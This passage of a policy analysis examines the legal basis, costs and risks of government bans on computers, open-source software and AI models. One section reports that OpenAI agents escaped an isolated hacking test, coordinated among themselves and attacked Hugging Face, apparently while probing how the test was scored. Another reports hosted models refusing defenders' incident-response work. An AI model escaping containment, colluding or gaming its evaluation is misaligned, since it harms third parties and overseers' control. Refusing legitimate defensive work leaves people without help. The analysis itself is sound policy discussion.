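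The closures worked well for reasons that mostly don't apply to computers. The government already had a list of licensed amateurs, most of them supported the war, and anyone could still use the telephone or post. Above all, a transmitter sends out a signal that others can detect. A computer running a program at home is harder to detect, like the receiver in the Bronx.

### What an American president could order today

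The law that Roosevelt used in 1941 is still in force as section 706 of the Communications Act. After proclaiming a war, a disaster or another national emergency, the President can close radio stations, have their equipment removed or let the government use them. The President can close wire networks only if there is a war or the threat of one, and that power ends no later than six months after the war or threat ends.

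Congress wrote section 706 of the Communications Act for telephones and radio. It might let a president shut down parts of the Internet in a war, but no court has decided how broadly it applies. An accident with AI would not obviously count as a threat of war. A laptop with Wi-Fi is arguably a radio station, so the President could perhaps order its owner to turn off the wireless connection, but section 706 does not mention the programs a laptop runs.

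The sanctions on Tornado Cash relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which requires an emergency that comes at least largely from abroad and lets the President restrict only dealings in which a foreigner has an interest. The law therefore doesn't normally cover a PC that an American already owns, even if a Chinese factory made it. New imports are easier to control. In June 2024 the Commerce Department used rules based on IEEPA to ban American sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky and, from a later date, updates to it. People who already had the software could keep using it.

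IEEPA also bars the President from restricting the import or export of "informational materials", such as books, films and CD-ROMs. In 2020 two federal judges relied on this exemption when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. There is a good argument that the exemption also covers published source code, and a weaker argument that it covers model weights.

In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the power to "regulate" imports under IEEPA does not let a president impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied partly on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress, while the other three thought the ordinary meaning of the law was enough. The ruling is of limited help to opponents of a sweeping computer ban, because IEEPA expressly lets the President "prohibit"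 some foreign transactions. A ban on importing certain computers would therefore fit its wording better than tariffs did.

A president could also claim power directly from the Constitution. Truman tried this in 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him about eight weeks later in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. Judges still use the test from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, under which a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. An order to give up home computers would have little chance under this test unless Congress had passed a law supporting it.

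Courts can take longer to stop an emergency order than they did in 1952. During the Covid pandemic, the federal health agency stopped landlords from evicting many tenants, using a 1944 law that mentions measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. The policy was in force for most of a year before the Supreme Court ended it in August 2021. A ban on computers with a weak legal basis could do a lot of damage if it lasted that long.

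Even Congress could not set aside the First Amendment because of an emergency. In 1971, during the Vietnam War, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the war. A ban on publishing code would have to overcome the same judicial suspicion of prior restraint (government orders that block publication in advance).

### Paying the owners

The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that this applies to movable goods as well as land. If Americans own 250 million PCs worth an average of $300 each, buying them all would cost $75 billion. Buying the chips in a data centre with 100,000 H100s, at $30,000 each, would cost $3 billion.

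A government may owe much less compensation if it bans something as dangerous than if it takes it for its own use. In 1887 the US Supreme Court rejected a Kansas brewer's claim for compensation after the state banned alcohol. In 2019 the federal government told owners of bump stocks, which let a rifle fire much faster, to destroy them or hand them in without payment, and the courts refused to award compensation. The Supreme Court overturned that ban in 2024 because the law did not cover bump stocks, which is a separate question from whether owners were owed compensation.

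Temporary closures can be cheaper still. *Prescribing Regulations Governing the Use, Control and Closing of Radio Stations* (Federal Register, 1941), an order by Roosevelt, provided for compensation when the government used or controlled a station, but not when it only closed one. A government might therefore order people to stop using certain chips, but let them keep the chips, without paying compensation. But the Australian gun buyback suggests that payment encourages people to comply, so a ban without it could be harder to enforce.

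### TikTok v. Garland

In April 2024 Congress passed a law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The app had about 170 million American users. The law barred app stores from offering TikTok and hosting companies from supporting it after 19 January 2025. Users faced no penalty, but a company that violated the law could owe up to $5,000 per user, or $850 billion if all 170 million were affected.

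The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v. Garland*, two days before the deadline. The Court assumed that the law restricted speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. It accepted that Congress could try to stop China from collecting sensitive data on so many Americans, and noted that TikTok could continue under another owner. This precedent would help a government that wanted to ban a particular foreign AI service. It would be less useful for banning open-source software in general, because published code may have no owner who can sell it, and a program can run on the user's own computer without sending data to anyone.

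TikTok went offline for less than a day. Trump, who had tried to ban it in his first term, returned to office on 20 January and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He kept extending the pause, although Congress had allowed only one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well under way. In January 2026 ByteDance transferred the American business to a joint venture in which it kept a stake of just under a fifth.

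Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores until mid-February 2025, when the Attorney General assured them in writing that they would not be punished. A large company may therefore obey a ban even after the President has said he won't enforce it, because a later administration could still collect the fines. But the case shows how much a ban depends on the President's willingness to enforce it, even when Congress and the courts support it.

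### Emergency law in Europe and Britain

Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which covers 46 countries, lets a government suspend many rights, including free expression, during a war or another emergency "threatening the life of the nation". It can suspend them only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it can never suspend the ban on torture. The US Constitution has no general clause for suspending rights in an emergency.

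Judges can review both claims. After September 2001, Britain used Article 15 to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In 2004 the country's highest court largely accepted that there was an emergency, but found the detentions disproportionate because British suspects who posed a similar threat stayed free. Parliament replaced the scheme the following year.

Proportionality also limits governments that have not declared an emergency. Broadly, a restriction must have a legitimate aim, help achieve it, go no further than necessary and do less harm than it prevents. The European Court of Human Rights has applied these ideas to technology. In 2012 it ruled against Turkey for blocking all of Google Sites, a free service for making websites, to block one page. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), it found that forcing the messaging service Telegram to decrypt the chats of a few suspects would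 weaken security for every user. A ban on general-purpose computers would face the same objection, since it would restrict everyone's machine to stop a few people from misusing theirs.

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 gives ministers, on paper, some of the broadest emergency powers in any democracy. They can make regulations without waiting for Parliament, including ones that allow property to be confiscated or destroyed, with or without compensation. An order to hand in certain computers could fall within these powers. But the need must be urgent, existing law must be inadequate, and the regulations must be proportionate to the emergency. They expire after 30 days unless ministers make new ones, and sooner if Parliament does not approve them within a week of receiving them. The maximum prison sentence for breaking them is three months. Ministers did not use these powers even during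 the Covid pandemic, when they relied on a public health law and a new act of Parliament.

### What disasters have changed

Two days after the attacks of September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for makers of encryption software to give the authorities a way to read encrypted data. A poll that week by Princeton Survey Research Associates found that 72 percent of Americans thought anti-encryption laws would help prevent similar attacks. Gregg dropped the idea in October, the same month Congress passed the Patriot Act, which made it easier for the government to obtain phone, Internet and business records.

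One likely reason for the difference is that phone companies could hand over records without their customers noticing, whereas weakening encryption would have affected every bank and online shop. The government had also stopped restricting most encryption exports the year before, and there was no clear evidence that the hijackers had depended on encryption.

After a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in 2015, the FBI asked a court to make Apple help unlock one attacker's iPhone. Two senators also drafted a bill requiring companies to decrypt data for the courts. The FBI then paid outsiders to unlock the phone, and Congress never passed the bill.

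Governments have banned physical objects after disasters. Britain outlawed almost all private handguns after a man killed 16 children and their teacher in Dunblane in 1996, and Australia agreed to ban rapid-fire guns within two weeks of the Port Arthur massacre. But most people in those countries didn't own a gun, and most owners could do without the banned types. After a disaster, a government can act fastest if it already has a legal power or a draft bill, and if the burden falls on a small group. A ban on AI chips in data centres comes much closer to meeting those conditions than a ban on PCs.

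### The July 2026 intrusion and the shutdown bills

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI got out of an internal hacking test and attacked Hugging Face. An AI agent is a model that can take a series of actions on a computer by itself. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, later reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

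Within days, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill requiring the most powerful models to have a "kill switch". Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that a company could pay up to $2 million a day for not having one and up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order.

Three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, have been working on a broader bill. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block releases. The negotiators had not published a text by mid-September and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. In the House, the FRONTIER Act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

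Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which has the most precise threshold. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent threat to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a judge to act. No other department or official could suspend a model. That would prevent another order like the one in June, which cut off Anthropic's models until the government lifted it after 18 days.

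| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | What they could order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieu and Moran's bill | An emergency such as loss of control, with details left to a federal cybersecurity agency | Department of Homeland Security | Shut down or limit a model |
| Senate draft | The government judges a model unsafe | The government, but the company can go to court | Block a release |
| FRONTIER Act | A dangerous model | The government | Halt deployment |
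| Anthropic's draft | An imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | Suspend a model's release or use |

The July intrusion would probably have qualified under Lieu and Moran's bill, because OpenAI had lost control of its agents. It would probably not have met Anthropic's threshold, since it hurt nobody and there is no sign of damage near $1 billion. A high threshold protects companies from arbitrary orders, but a judge may have little time to act once a threat that serious is imminent. A vaguer trigger allows faster action but is easier to abuse. The Sanders-Casar bill differs from all four because it would pause the development of advanced AI without waiting for an emergency.

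No shutdown order would have stopped the July attack, because nobody knew whom to send it to. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company connected it to its own agents only on 20 July. A kill switch would not have worked against a downloaded model either.

By 1 December none of these proposals had become law. The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate, Lau and colleagues report. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, is rewriting it to keep stricter state laws in force and to require audits when AI systems help build new models. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes.

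Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda in January, but Democrats will still need help to pass a bill. They are four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end debate in the Senate, and well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto. The intrusion has made shutdown powers respectable in both parties, but it has not led to a serious proposal in Congress to restrict ordinary computers.

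### How long emergency powers last

There is plenty of evidence for critics' frequent warning that governments don't give up emergency powers. Most of the Patriot Act's temporary surveillance powers were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made 14 of the 16 permanent a few months later. Presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran, declared in 1979, for more than 45 years. When the main export control law expired in 1994, presidents used IEEPA to keep its rules in force for most of the next 24 years. The encryption rules that Bernstein and Junger challenged in peacetime therefore depended on a declared emergency.

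Other emergency powers did end. Amateur radio resumed after both world wars. Britain introduced compulsory identity cards in 1939 and abolished them in 1952, nearly seven years after the war ended. Congress and President Biden ended the national emergency over Covid in April 2023. The part of the Patriot Act that had been used to collect phone records in bulk expired in 2020, five years after Congress stopped that collection.

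The powers that lasted were mostly easy for the government to renew and hard for ordinary people to notice. A president can extend a national emergency for a year with a signature, while Congress needs enough votes to override a veto to end one against his wishes. The radio bans, by contrast, took something away from an organised group that wanted it back.

A ban on ordinary computers would anger far more people than the radio bans did, so a democracy would probably struggle to keep it for long. Registration of AI chips and monitoring of data centres would be easier to maintain, because few voters would notice them. The radio bans also had an obvious end point, the end of the wars that justified them. If a government banned a program because one copy could cause a catastrophe, the danger would remain for as long as anyone might still have a copy.

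## What a ban would cost

The cost of a ban, and who would bear it, depends on whether it removes open-source software, locks every consumer device or caps AI computing power. Economists have estimated the monetary value of open-source software, but the estimate is disputed. Only partial figures exist for device locks and computing caps, such as the losses from a large computer failure and the amount companies now spend on data centres.

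### Replacing open-source software

Almost all commercial software contains open-source parts. Black Duck, a company that audits software, found open-source code in 98 percent of the 947 commercial codebases it examined between November 2024 and October 2025. Its *2026 OSSRA Report* gives an average of 1,180 open-source components per application, up from 911 a year earlier. Companies that commission audits, often because of a merger, are not a random sample, but the share across all commercial software is probably also very high.

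The best-known estimate of what open-source code is worth comes from *The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024). It puts the cost of rewriting the most widely used packages once at $4.15 billion. If every company had to write its own copy of each package it uses, the total would be $8.8 trillion.

They drew on a census of the packages inside companies' software and on scans of nearly nine million websites, as The Stack explains. They then counted the lines of code in each package and used a standard formula, COCOMO II, to estimate the labour needed to write it. With the formula's default settings:

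months of one person's work = 2.94 × (thousands of lines)^1.0997

A package of 100,000 lines would take about 465 months of work to write. At an assumed wage of $5,000 a month, that is about $2.3 million. If 2,000 companies use the package and each writes its own version, the total cost is about $4.7 billion.

The two totals differ so much because the larger one counts the same work again for every company that uses it. Dividing $8.8 trillion by $4.15 billion gives about 2,100, which is roughly the average number of companies using each package, weighted by the package's cost. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou think they underestimated the value because their data leave out operating systems such as Linux. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding* (2024) criticises the focus on lines of code for ignoring maintenance, which can go on for decades.

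Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, objects that if 2,000 companies needed the same program, most would buy it from whoever wrote it first rather than write their own. He points to an appendix in which Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou assume that one company recreates each package and sells it. That method gives a value of $177 million, compared with the $3.4 trillion that companies already spend on software.

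But replacing the code would cost more than $177 million, which is less than a twentieth of what it would cost to write the packages once. A seller would have to recover that cost, and without a free rival it could charge far more. The total is therefore probably well above $4 billion and well below $8.8 trillion, depending heavily on how many sellers competed. Software companies would also need time, because their own products contain the banned code. Meanwhile, hospitals and banks would have to run old code without fixes or switch it off.

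These are all one-off costs, but a ban would also reduce output every year. Tidelift cites a study for the European Commission which estimated that open-source software contributed €65 to €95 billion to the EU economy in 2018, or about 0.5 to 0.7 percent of output. The same share of a $110 trillion world economy would be roughly $530 to $770 billion a year. This extrapolation is crude, but it gives a better idea of the yearly cost than the $8.8 trillion figure does.

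### Locking every consumer device

The lock would be fairly cheap, because most new phones and PCs can already check signatures. Deciding which programs to sign would cost more. Black Duck tracks more than ten million open-source projects. If a reviewer spent one eight-hour day on each, at $100 an hour, the first review would cost $8 billion and require about 45,000 full-time reviewers for a year. Reviewing four updates a year to each project just as carefully would cost another $32 billion annually. Most volunteers couldn't pay for this, so without public money many projects would no longer run on ordinary devices.

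Whoever controls the approved list could also charge developers for access to customers. Apple's standard commission on app sales has long been 30 percent, or 15 percent for small developers. At those rates, a gatekeeper would collect $15 to $30 billion from every $100 billion of PC software sold. Much of this would be a transfer from developers and customers to the gatekeeper, which economists don't count as a loss to society. Society would lose the programs that nobody writes because the fee makes them unprofitable, and the sales that don't happen because the fee raises prices.

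A faulty lock could disable working computers, and a failure in July 2024 gives some idea of how disruptive that might be. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a defective update to Windows computers that ran its software. The software works deep inside Windows, so the defect crashed the machines and crashed them again whenever they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

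The insurer Parametrix estimated that the failure cost America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. Dividing this by 8.5 million machines gives about $635 each. At that rate, disabling a billion Windows devices for a similar time would cost about $635 billion.

That figure is a rough guide, even for a short failure. Many of the 8.5 million machines belonged to organisations outside the 500 companies, so the true loss per machine could be higher. But CrowdStrike's customers were mostly large organisations, and a crashed check-in system at an airport costs far more than a crashed laptop at home. The affected organisations could also fall back on phones, Apple computers and Linux servers that still worked. If every computer had stopped at once, losses would have grown much faster than the number of machines.

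The CrowdStrike failure is even weaker evidence of what a permanent rule would do. People would adapt to a lock over several years, but they had no warning in July 2024. A lock would also leave approved email and accounting programs running, so the main harm would be losing the use of unapproved programs. The failure is better evidence of what can happen when millions of machines depend on one supplier.

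### Capping AI computing power

Companies now spend so much on AI data centres that a strict cap would be very disruptive. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They expect to invest $720 to $740 billion for the full year. Bank of America has forecast that the largest cloud companies could invest up to $1.16 trillion in 2027 (LaC News24, *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, 2026). These totals include some buildings and equipment unrelated to AI.

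Investment in data centres is a poor measure of what a cap would cost, because a company that can't build one can spend the money on something else. Society loses only the difference between what the data centre would have produced and what the money produces instead. A cap that forced companies to switch off chips they already own would be more wasteful, because they can't get back the money they spent on them.

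Revenue is a better guide to what AI is worth to its users today. Anthropic reported about $17 billion for the third quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI made about $10 billion, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Together, that is about $108 billion at an annual rate, though the two companies have calculated revenue differently. Customers presumably value the service at more than they pay, but supplying it uses a lot of chips and electricity, and Anthropic still made an operating loss in the quarter.

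Most of the cost of a cap would therefore be lost growth, and forecasts of that growth vary widely. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). It almost certainly expects its revenue to rise several times over. Investors in other companies are less sure. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after operating costs and investment in the third quarter of 2025, but fell $45.2 billion short a year later. Technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their results, according to Financial Times figures cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. OpenAI's annualized revenue also stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized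 Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

The cost of a cap depends as much on its design as on the forecast for AI progress. MIRI's draft treaty would let companies keep running existing models, so much of today's revenue could continue, but the world would lose whatever larger models might have added. If that were 1 percent of world output, the cost would be about $1.1 trillion a year. If AI progress was about to stall anyway, the cost would be far lower.

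### Hugging Face's investigation

Some costs of a ban are hard to price, including the loss of tools that defenders use in an emergency. In July 2026, Hugging Face used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents because closed models had refused. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) quotes Hugging Face as naming Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused much of the work. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the order of events, list the passwords and keys the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

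The case shows that an open-weight model can be useful when a hosted model isn't, but a hosted version with fewer safeguards, offered to trusted investigators, might also have worked. Uren notes that Anthropic and OpenAI already give leading security companies access to powerful hacking models through schemes called Glasswing and Daybreak. A company outside such a scheme would have to get approval in the middle of an attack, and would still have to send its secrets to the host. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a suitable model ready in advance, and says that its experience is no argument against safeguards on hosted models.

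### Security research, competition and surveillance

A ban would also make it harder for outsiders to find flaws in software. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logging in to a computer took about half a second too long. He traced the delay to XZ Utils, an open-source compression tool included in many Linux systems, and found that someone had hidden a back door in it. Few systems had adopted the infected version by then. Freund could investigate because the code was public. But openness had also helped the attacker, who won the maintainer's trust by contributing to the project for more than two years.

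Open-source software has security risks, and a ban would remove some of them. Black Duck describes a self-copying program, Shai-Hulud, that compromised more than 500 open-source packages in September 2025. But companies would still face attacks on closed software, and fewer people would be able to look for its flaws.

The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* warns that restrictions on AI models would stop American researchers from examining foreign models that everyone else could still use. A government could reduce this harm by exempting researchers, but it would then have to decide who counts as one. An unpaid volunteer would probably find it harder to qualify than a large company.

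Industry groups argued in July 2026 that restrictions on open weights would also reduce competition. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the joint industry letter organised by Nvidia, says that open weights let customers use cheaper models for simple jobs, save the most expensive ones for hard problems, and avoid depending on one supplier. It also says that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". The Atlantic Council reports that two days before the letter, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies called a ban on foreign models a "tax on intelligence". They cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who replied used open-weight models in their products.

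Cheap alternatives plausibly restrain prices, but neither group estimated the savings. Y Combinator surveyed founders in its own network, who may use open models more than most businesses do. A ban on only Chinese models would cost less than a ban on all open weights, at least while the still-available American models were nearly as good.

Dependence on approved suppliers would also give governments more power. When the Commerce Department's June order led Anthropic to switch off Fable, customers had no copies of their own to run. A company that had built its product around Fable had to find another model or wait.

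The harm from surveillance is even harder to estimate, partly because it depends on who later holds the information. In November 2020 many Mac owners found that their programs would barely open, because an Apple server that checked the developers' certificates was overloaded. The incident drew attention to the checks, which Macs sent unencrypted, so someone watching the connection could learn which developer's program a person was opening. Apple said it had never linked the checks to users' identities, and promised to encrypt them and let users opt out. Under a mandatory lock, a government might forbid opting out and demand the records.

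### Harm from models that nobody can recall

Allowing open weights also carries a risk, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are released. Even the companies that signed the July letter accepted this, and added that modified versions are hard to trace.

According to Uren, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Chinese open-weight models from mid-April trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 by four to seven months. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models behind the attack on Hugging Face, together with a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released. If the gap stays the same, anyone with enough hardware could have a model with comparable hacking skills by early 2027, and could strip out its safeguards. Uren also expects open models to reach that level soon. However, the gap varies between skills, and Chinese developers' recent decisions to remove hacking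 abilities from their models could widen it.

That delay is useful to defenders. If a closed model can find a flaw in a bank's software in July, the bank has until about the following winter to fix it before an open model can find it. A ban would give slower organisations more time, provided it kept the weights from attackers as well as from law-abiding users.

The Open Source Initiative told the White House in 2025 that research had found no evidence that open-weight models are easier to misuse than closed ones. The research predates the hacking incidents of 2026, so it is weak evidence about the newest models. But the initiative is right that a fair comparison must also count misuse of closed models.

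A developer can't undo a release, so waiting helps most when tests are likely to reveal something soon. If nobody would learn anything from a six-month delay, the delay only postpones the benefits.

### The break-even test

A simple test compares the cost of a ban with the loss it might prevent. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss *L*, and without a ban the chance of it happening in any year is *p*. The expected yearly loss is *p* × *L*. A ban costs *C* a year and lowers the chance by *d*, so the expected cost with the ban is (*p* − *d*) × *L* + *C*. That is smaller than *p* × *L* only if:

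*d* > *C* / *L*

If a ban costs $1 trillion a year and the catastrophe it is meant to prevent would cost $100 trillion, almost a full year of world output, the ban is worth its cost only if it lowers the yearly chance of that catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Cutting the chance from 3 percent to 1.5 percent would be enough, but if the chance were only 0.5 percent to begin with, even eliminating it would not justify the ban.

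The table shows the reduction needed for other costs and losses. The $100 billion row is close to the current revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the $600 billion row is within the rough estimate for open-source software. The $14 trillion column matches the IMF's 2022 estimate of the output the world would lose to the Covid pandemic by the end of 2024. That estimate leaves out the value of the lives lost.

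| Yearly cost of the ban | $14 trillion loss | $100 trillion loss | $8,000 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.7 points | 0.1 points | 0.001 points |
| $600 billion | 4.3 points | 0.6 points | 0.008 points |
| $1 trillion | 7.1 points | 1 point | 0.013 points |

A ban that costs $1 trillion a year would cost more than it saves if it prevented a loss of less than $1 trillion, even one that would otherwise happen every year. This rules out a broad ban as a response to something like the CrowdStrike failure.

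The test depends on how much the ban reduces the danger, which can be much less than the danger itself. Suppose the yearly chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe is 2 percent, and half of that chance comes from foreign governments that would ignore the ban. A ban that stopped everyone else would lower the chance by one percentage point and, at a cost of $1 trillion a year, just break even. If it removed only half of the risk from everyone else, it would lower the chance by half a point and fail the test.

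A ban can also pass the test and still be the wrong choice, if a cheaper policy would achieve most of the benefit. Suppose a ban would cost $1 trillion a year and lower the annual chance of a $100 trillion loss by 1.2 percentage points, which is worth $1.2 trillion a year. If monitoring large data centres would cost $50 billion a year and lower the chance by 0.8 points, it would achieve two-thirds as much for a twentieth of the price. Going from monitoring to a full ban would cost another $950 billion a year and prevent only $400 billion of expected losses.

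### If the loss is human extinction

Even an expensive ban looks cheap compared with extinction, if the ban works. American agencies commonly value each death prevented by a safety rule at more than $10 million. Valuing eight billion lives at a much lower $1 million each gives the $8,000 trillion in the table's last column. At that value, a ban costing $1 trillion a year would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of extinction by one in 8,000.

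The economist Charles Jones estimated in 2025 that the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of its output during the Covid pandemic to address a risk of death of roughly 0.3 percent, and he used the comparison to argue for spending far more on AI safety. His argument supports spending on whatever reduces the risk most per dollar, which may or may not be a ban.

If the calculation also counts people who might be born in the future, the loss becomes so large that a one-in-a-billion reduction in risk could justify almost any sacrifice. Some philosophers accept this, while others call it fanaticism and take it as a sign that expected value is the wrong guide for tiny probabilities. In practice, nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion reduction from no change or a small increase.

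A ban can create dangers of its own. If it adds a yearly chance *r* of some other loss *M*, it passes the test only if:

*d* × *L* > *C* + *r* × *M*

Suppose a ban costs $1 trillion a year and lowers the chance of a $100 trillion AI disaster by 1.5 percentage points. The expected benefit is $1.5 trillion, so the ban would normally pass a cost-benefit test. But if enforcing it raised the chance of an equally costly war by 0.6 points, the total expected cost would be $1.6 trillion, which is more than the benefit.

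When both the danger a ban would reduce and the danger it would create could end in extinction, its cost in dollars hardly matters, and the main question is which danger is larger. Supporters of a strict treaty think superintelligence is so likely to kill everyone that almost no plan for stopping it could be more dangerous. A sceptic who puts that chance at one in 100,000 a year would worry more about attacks on a nuclear power's data centres. A ban might also slow medical research that could stop a pandemic, or help a government build a dictatorship that its citizens could never remove. Nobody has reliable figures for any of these risks, so people who agree on a ban's cost in dollars can still disagree about whether to have one.
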